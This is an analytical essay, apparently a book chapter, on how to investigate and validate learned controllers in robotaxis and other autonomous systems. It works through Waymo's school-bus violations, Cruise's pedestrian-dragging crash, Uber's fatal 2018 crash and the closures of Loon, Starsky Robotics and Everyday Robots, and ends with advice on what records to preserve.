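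The November correction could not have prevented this, because it works only if the system, or the person it consults, recognises that the school bus's signals are active. It made staying still for an active bus a higher priority than keeping out of the way. Waymo met the district in December to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it also considered recognition part of the problem. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents.

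The case also shows why engineers can't assume that an update affects only the part they changed. The fault occurred only when the new prediction method was combined with the older features for keeping out of the way, so testing each part separately might not have revealed it. If the correction left the mistaken predictions in place, they could still affect other manoeuvres.

Waymo doesn't specify in the recall report which of these parts were trained networks, and the correction it describes sounds more like a change to a rule than retraining. Retraining would be harder to check. Adding hundreds of school-bus examples to the training data might teach a network to stay stopped, but it might also change how the network responds to a fire engine or a parked yellow lorry, and engineers couldn't detect that change by reading the code.

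Travis Pickford, a senior school police officer, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas about 98 per cent of ticketed human drivers received no second ticket that semester. That figure is weak evidence that the drivers learned, because if 7,000 tickets fell at random on 350,000 drivers, about 99 per cent of the ticketed drivers would get only one. Pickford is right, though, that a ticketed driver can behave differently the next morning, while every car in the fleet keeps the fault until Waymo releases a new version.

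Waymo says its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers, who often pass stopped buses too. Five of them also passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's 24 violations were about 1 in 300 of those Austin recorded, so its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 1 in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. An outsider would need to know their actual share to check Waymo's claim.

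The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. That would have prevented most of the violations before anyone understood their cause, but it would also have removed about eight hours of service a day. Waymo refused. A company could agree in advance to a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops during those hours after a set number of violations. The parties could then apply that threshold instead of arguing about whether the latest correction had worked.

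### Finding a cause without explaining the network

An investigator starts with the recorded inputs, the commands, the software version and any messages to remote staff. These records often answer the most urgent question. After a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, local authorities reported that its driver assistance had been engaged. But Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports the investigators' preliminary finding that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator fully. They could establish this without explaining the network. The recording doesn't show why he pressed it, and he said he had passed out. The record should continue after the impact, because what a car does next can matter as much as the collision, as it did in Cruise's crash of October 2023.

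If the policy was in control when the failure occurred, engineers replay the recorded inputs through the same software version. If the replay doesn't reproduce the original action, the cause may be a timing problem, a hardware fault or something missing from the log.

Once engineers can reproduce the failure, they change one factor at a time, but they should also test the likely factors in combination. For example, they could replay one of Waymo's autumn events with the old or new prediction method, and with the features for keeping out of the way on or off. If Waymo's account is right, the car would drive past the bus in only one of these four replays, the one with the new method and the features on. Changing either factor would make the fault disappear, so engineers who tried only one would blame that one and miss the other.

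Then they check whether the correction works in similar situations, such as with different buses, light patterns, directions of approach and weather. In early December the Austin district provided seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district counted two or three more violations afterwards. Even a well-planned four-hour session covers few of the possible conditions. For example, eight light patterns, six approaches, five lighting conditions and four traffic arrangements make 960 combinations, and two cars that each complete a run every five minutes can try only 96 of them in that time.

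The rest of the evidence has to come from simulation and service. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 3,000, Waymo would need ten weeks without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 encounters.

A replay can also estimate what another driver would have done, but the estimate depends on what the investigator holds fixed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school, and she suffered minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

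If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.2, so the human starts braking 2 metres later. At 17 mph that is about a quarter of a second, a plausible delay. But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of them would have stopped before reaching the child, even with the slower reaction. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave in school zones, including its speed, a question not covered by Waymo's comparison.

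### Remote assistance and attention

Remote assistants usually answer a driverless car's queries or suggest a route, while the car steers itself. They also help after accidents. After one in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

For its report *Remote Backseat Operators*, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American companies about their remote assistance. It found large differences in the assistants' qualifications, response times and the share of work done overseas. A validator therefore can't assume that one company's remote assistance is as reliable as another's, and should include each company's assistance in its safety case along with the policy.

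The error of 12 January is easy to make when the usual answer is "No". Suppose assistants receive 1,000 questions about whether a bus's signals are active, and the signals are active in only ten. If the assistants always answer "No", they are right 99 per cent of the time but send ten cars past stopped buses. Airport security staff have a similar problem because weapons are rare, and some airports insert false images of weapons into the X-ray display to measure how many the staff miss. A robotaxi company could test its assistants in the same way by inserting recorded questions with known answers.

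It could also make the safer answer easier to give. Waiting behind a bus for another minute does little harm, so the car could stay put unless two assistants independently agree that the bus's signals are off. Two assistants watching the same video would still make some of the same mistakes, for instance when glare hides the lights.

Remote assistance can also fail because too many cars need it at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends a question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about four assistants are busy, so a staff of ten would usually be enough. But if a power failure stops all 1,000 cars at the same time, the last one waits 50 minutes for an answer.

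A supervisor watching a policy that is usually right can notice a visible mistake, a rise in requests for help, or a car that keeps hesitating at the same junction. A correct action taken for the wrong reason is much harder to notice, like the stops near cyclists that actually came from emergency braking. Long periods without errors also make people less attentive. Companies should therefore measure how often and how quickly supervisors catch deliberately inserted faults, instead of assuming that a person who is present will intervene in time.

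## Learning from projects that were shut down

Monitoring stops when a project closes, and after that people can judge how well its controller worked only from the records left behind. Between 2020 and 2024, five projects with learned controllers or trained driving software closed, lost their funding or changed hands. Two had a serious accident beforehand, but none of the five owners or founders gave a bad controller as the main reason for stopping.

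| Project | How it ended | Main reason given | What the record shows about the controller | What others received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loon (balloons) | Alphabet closed it in January 2021 | Costs too high for a lasting business | It outperformed the hand-written controller in simulation and two flight trials | Engineering record, flight data, patent pledge, simulator, a trained network |
| Cruise (robotaxis) | General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 | Time and money needed to expand, and competition | The car misread a collision and dragged a pedestrian | Two commissioned reviews, one redacted, and recall documents |
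| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber sold it in December 2020 | Uber wanted to become profitable | The car never identified a pedestrian or predicted her path | A public accident report; staff and technology went to Aurora |
| Starsky Robotics (lorries) | Closed in early 2020 | Investors would not provide more money | One short motorway run with nobody on board | The founder's essay |
| Everyday Robots (office robots) | Alphabet closed it in early 2023 | Cost cuts across Alphabet | The robots sorted about 84 per cent of waste correctly in tests | Research papers and data; some staff and technology went to Google |

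### Loon's business failed while its steering improved

Loon began at X, Alphabet's laboratory for risky new projects. In *Loons Final Flight*, X's head, Teller (2021), wrote that the road to commercial viability had been "much longer and riskier than hoped". Li reports in *Alphabet shutting down Loon balloons over lack of 'long-term, sustainable business'* that Teller recommended ending Loon's funding but still called it a successful experiment.

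Loon's intended customers, mobile operators, doubted that the idea would work technically or politically. An operator needed several balloons at once, and according to Dave (2021), each cost tens of thousands of dollars and lasted about five months. Rich DeVaul, one of Loon's founders, told Dave that growing demand had made ordinary towers worth building in more places than he had expected. Regulatory delays also set back the start of the Kenyan service by years.

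None of these accounts blames the learned controller, and Alexander and colleagues write that Loon expected all its future steering controllers to use reinforcement learning. Steering was still part of the commercial problem, because each balloon spent only a small fraction of its life over customers. The wind eventually carried it away, and the return to Kenya took 30 days on average.

If a balloon serves Kenya for 10 days and then takes 30 to return, it is in service a quarter of the time, so keeping one overhead takes a fleet of four. In simulation, Loon's learned controller kept balloons in range 36 per cent longer than StationSeeker did. If it also made each stay 36 per cent longer, the fleet would shrink to 3.2 balloons. Loon estimated that a propeller adding 3 m/s of sideways speed would cut the return to six days, which would shrink the fleet to 1.6 with 10-day stays.

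Even the best controller can't hold a balloon in place when the winds at every height are fast and blow the same way. Loon was designing a propelled airship when it closed. Its engineers thought each airship would cost 5 to 10 times as much as a balloon and might earn 10 to 50 times as much, but it never went into service, so these are only internal estimates.

### What Loon released and what it kept

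Loon left an unusually large archive. Besides the engineering record, it includes position and sensor readings from all 2,131 flights, a total of 218 years of flying, which Loon (2021) published after the closure. Before closing, Loon (2020) had shared only selected flight segments, and only with approved users. X's *Keeping Loons Legacy Aloft* (2021) includes a promise not to enforce 270 patents and applications, and reports that other patents went to the balloon maker Raven and to SoftBank. In 2022 Google researchers released the public simulator with a version of the trained network.

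The flight data let outsiders check some of Loon's claims. Alexander and colleagues say that Loon's balloons consistently lasted more than 300 days, which is hard to reconcile with the five months that Dave reports. The average over all 2,131 flights is 37 days, but that includes years of early prototypes. A researcher could settle the question by calculating how long the last generation of balloons flew.

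The same data are nearly useless for judging the learned controller. *Loon Flight Data* (Rhodes and Candido, 2021) includes whether a balloon was being directed to climb or descend, but its guide lists no field for the controller in charge, the balloon's target, its battery charge or the forecast it had. If a balloon ended up 200 km from Kenya, an outsider can't tell whether the learned controller or StationSeeker let it drift, or whether Dispatch had sent it elsewhere.

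Datapages' *Project Loon* offers 938 segments from 385 flights, all from periods when the balloons were drifting passively. Researchers removed the effects of manoeuvres from the data and used it to study waves in the stratosphere. An archive can be excellent for atmospheric science but lack the information needed to validate a controller.

Loon also kept its training code and its own simulator private. Outsiders can run the released network, as a research team did in 2025 to compare it with a planner, but they can't repeat the training that produced it. The patent pledge doesn't solve this problem, because the patent application doesn't specify the reward used in training.

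### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what the car did from two reviews that Cruise had commissioned:

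1. The woman stepped onto the crossing 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. A trained model predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it.
2. She stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The software had predicted paths for her and for the human driver's car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check for collisions between other road users.
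3. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in full view of the robotaxi's camera. The software then tracked her only intermittently.
4. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21 feet ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided her. Instead, the car hit her at 18.6 mph and braked hard only afterwards.
5. The collision detector classified the impact as coming from the side. The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
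6. The car stopped again because a wheel was slipping. It never recognised that she was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent carried out the technical review. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent identified errors in the car's estimates of where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Exponent found no broken hardware or software failure. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, in which a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough.

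The trained prediction in step 1 was a poor reason to accelerate towards someone on a crossing, and Koopman points out that California's rules require drivers to slow down. But the dragging came from a safety feature that Cruise had designed to move the car out of the traffic lane after a minor collision. The car misjudged what had happened, so the feature caused serious harm. A validator who reviewed only the learned parts would have missed this risk.

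Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. A rule that keeps the car still whenever it may have touched a person would sometimes block a lane for a few minutes. Engineers could add and test such a rule without having to explain how any neural network works.

### What Cruise told the regulators

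By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day the company met federal, state and city officials. In the review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had played or tried to play the full video in these meetings but had not mentioned the dragging to most of the officials, because they expected the video to "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented the officials from seeing it properly. Cruise showed journalists a version that ended before its car hit her.

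California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But the firm had not interviewed the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the review does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

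In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Anyone who read only the commissioned review would have judged the company's conduct less harshly.

General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and moved the technical work to driver assistance for its own cars. The crash and the way Cruise handled it probably influenced the decision, because they had halted Cruise's driverless service for more than a year while Waymo kept expanding. It is unclear from these events how much the driving software contributed to the decision.

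### Uber's test car and its safety culture

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one employee at the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report is still one of the most detailed public accounts of how a self-driving system failed.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

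The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point because earlier versions had raised too many false alarms. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² without the delay, it would have hit her at about 15 mph instead of 39. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control. In most of the variations Volvo simulated, this braking prevented the crash.

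These were mostly design decisions, and engineers could have questioned all of them without looking inside a trained network. For example, simulating a pedestrian who crosses in the middle of a block might have exposed both the prediction fault and the one-second wait.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers, both of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager or formal safety plan. A few months earlier, it had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones.

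Uber resumed limited testing at the end of 2018 and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora two years later, while trying to make the company profitable. It also invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal, and Aurora's trucks now carry freight without drivers. The sale is therefore poor evidence either that the technology was worthless or that Aurora has corrected every fault the NTSB found.

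### Two quieter endings

Starsky Robotics used software to drive lorries on motorways and had people drive them remotely for the rest of each journey. In June 2019, one of its lorries drove 9.4 miles along a Florida motorway with nobody on board. Nine months later, its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, announced the company's closure in an essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics*.

He writes that the company did little except safety work for nearly two years before that run. Its engineers documented the system, built a backup, tested until something failed, repaired it and started again. He says investors could not see the value of this work and were more impressed by new features. He also blames the company's failure on slow progress in machine learning and investors' dislike of his business model. This is the founder's own account, and investors might have told it differently.

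Seltz-Axmacher put the chance of a fatal accident on the run at one in a million, but acknowledged that investors had little reason to believe him. The run couldn't confirm the figure, because a lorry with a one in 100 chance of a fatal accident would also usually have arrived safely. Over 9.4 miles, one in a million amounts to about 11 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, roughly ten times the average American death rate, which may be acceptable for one demonstration but not for a fleet.

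Everyday Robots had more than 100 one-armed robots on wheels, which wiped tables and sorted rubbish in Google's offices. In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe how 23 of them learned to move misplaced items between recycling, compost and landfill bins. The robots practised for two years in simulation, in training rooms and at real waste stations.

In 4,800 test trials, the robots sorted about 84 per cent of objects correctly. In three office deployments, they reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 40 to 50 per cent. These results measure the sorting well, but they don't measure how often a robot might bump into someone in a corridor.

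Alphabet closed Everyday Robots in early 2023 during wider cost cuts and moved some of its staff and technology to Google's research teams. Google had already used the robots to train RT-1, a policy that follows spoken or written instructions. It later released about 130,000 of the recorded demonstrations, which other laboratories have used to train their own robots. The project failed as a separate business, but its data may have had more influence after the closure than before.

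### Two mistakes to avoid

A project's closure isn't evidence that its controller failed. Loon's learned controller improved the steering of its balloons, but they still cost too much to operate. Similarly, a company may survive because its owner is more patient, not because its controller is better.

It is just as wrong to conclude that a controller was safe because its project ended without a disaster. Before its crash, Cruise reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had less than half as many collisions as human ride-hail drivers. That could have been true while every car had the fault in its pull-over feature.

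When Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, it estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. If the estimate was right, a fleet with the same fault had a 61 to 95 per cent chance of driving that far without such a crash. If General Motors had withdrawn in September 2023, before the collision, people might now think Cruise had a good safety record and closed because its owner was impatient.

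Loon's record is much longer, but it is also too short to show that the balloons met an aviation safety target. Alexander and colleagues mention one such target, at most 1.5 catastrophic accidents per 100 million flight hours. Even if Loon had no catastrophic accidents in its 1.9 million flight hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate would be about 160 per 100 million hours, more than 100 times the target. The learned controller flew the balloons for only part of that time. Alexander and colleagues add that a target per flight hour suits passenger aircraft better than balloons, because the risk from a balloon depends on the people below.

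Accidents also affect how much outsiders can learn. The public knows in detail how Uber's and Cruise's cars failed because people were hurt and the authorities demanded answers. A company that closes without an accident can choose what to release, and its staff are busy looking for other jobs. It should therefore decide what to archive, and pay for the archive, while it is still operating.

### What to preserve when a project closes

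- **The policy that was in service.** It should still run, and its inputs should be fully documented. The 2025 planner team could compare its planner with the released network, but not with the improved version, which isn't available.
- **The training code and settings.** Without Loon's, nobody can retrain the network to find out whether the released copy was a lucky one, or whether training it for a wider region cost it performance in the public simulator.
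- **Logs that identify the controller, its version, its inputs and its goal.** Researchers can't compare controllers with Loon's flight data because most of these details are missing.
- **The result of every trial, including the baseline's.** Candido gives no figures for the Pacific trial, and the data behind the published analysis were available only on request. A request is useful only while someone still has the files.
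- **Every intervention by a guard, a supervisor or remote staff, with the total distance or time.** Loon's published record doesn't include this rate.
- **Complete investigations of failures.** Koopman could establish that earlier braking would have avoided the woman because the technical review included times to a hundredth of a second. But the review's redactions hide details such as the direction she was moving when the first car hit her. A company could give a regulator or university the full version under restricted access.
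- **Whatever the company showed or sent to regulators.** Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video Cruise had played to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and this was one of the main facts in dispute.
- **The safety case and the evidence behind it.** Seltz-Axmacher's one in a million might have been a careful calculation or a guess. His essay doesn't include the calculation, so readers can't tell.
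- **An outside host, a clear licence and a copy of all the software needed.** Loon placed its flight data in a public research archive and let anyone reuse its engineering record, so both outlasted the company. Software needs more care. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed in September 2025 that nobody had updated the balloon simulator's code since July 2024. If it stops working on newer computers, researchers will lose the easiest way to test Loon's network.
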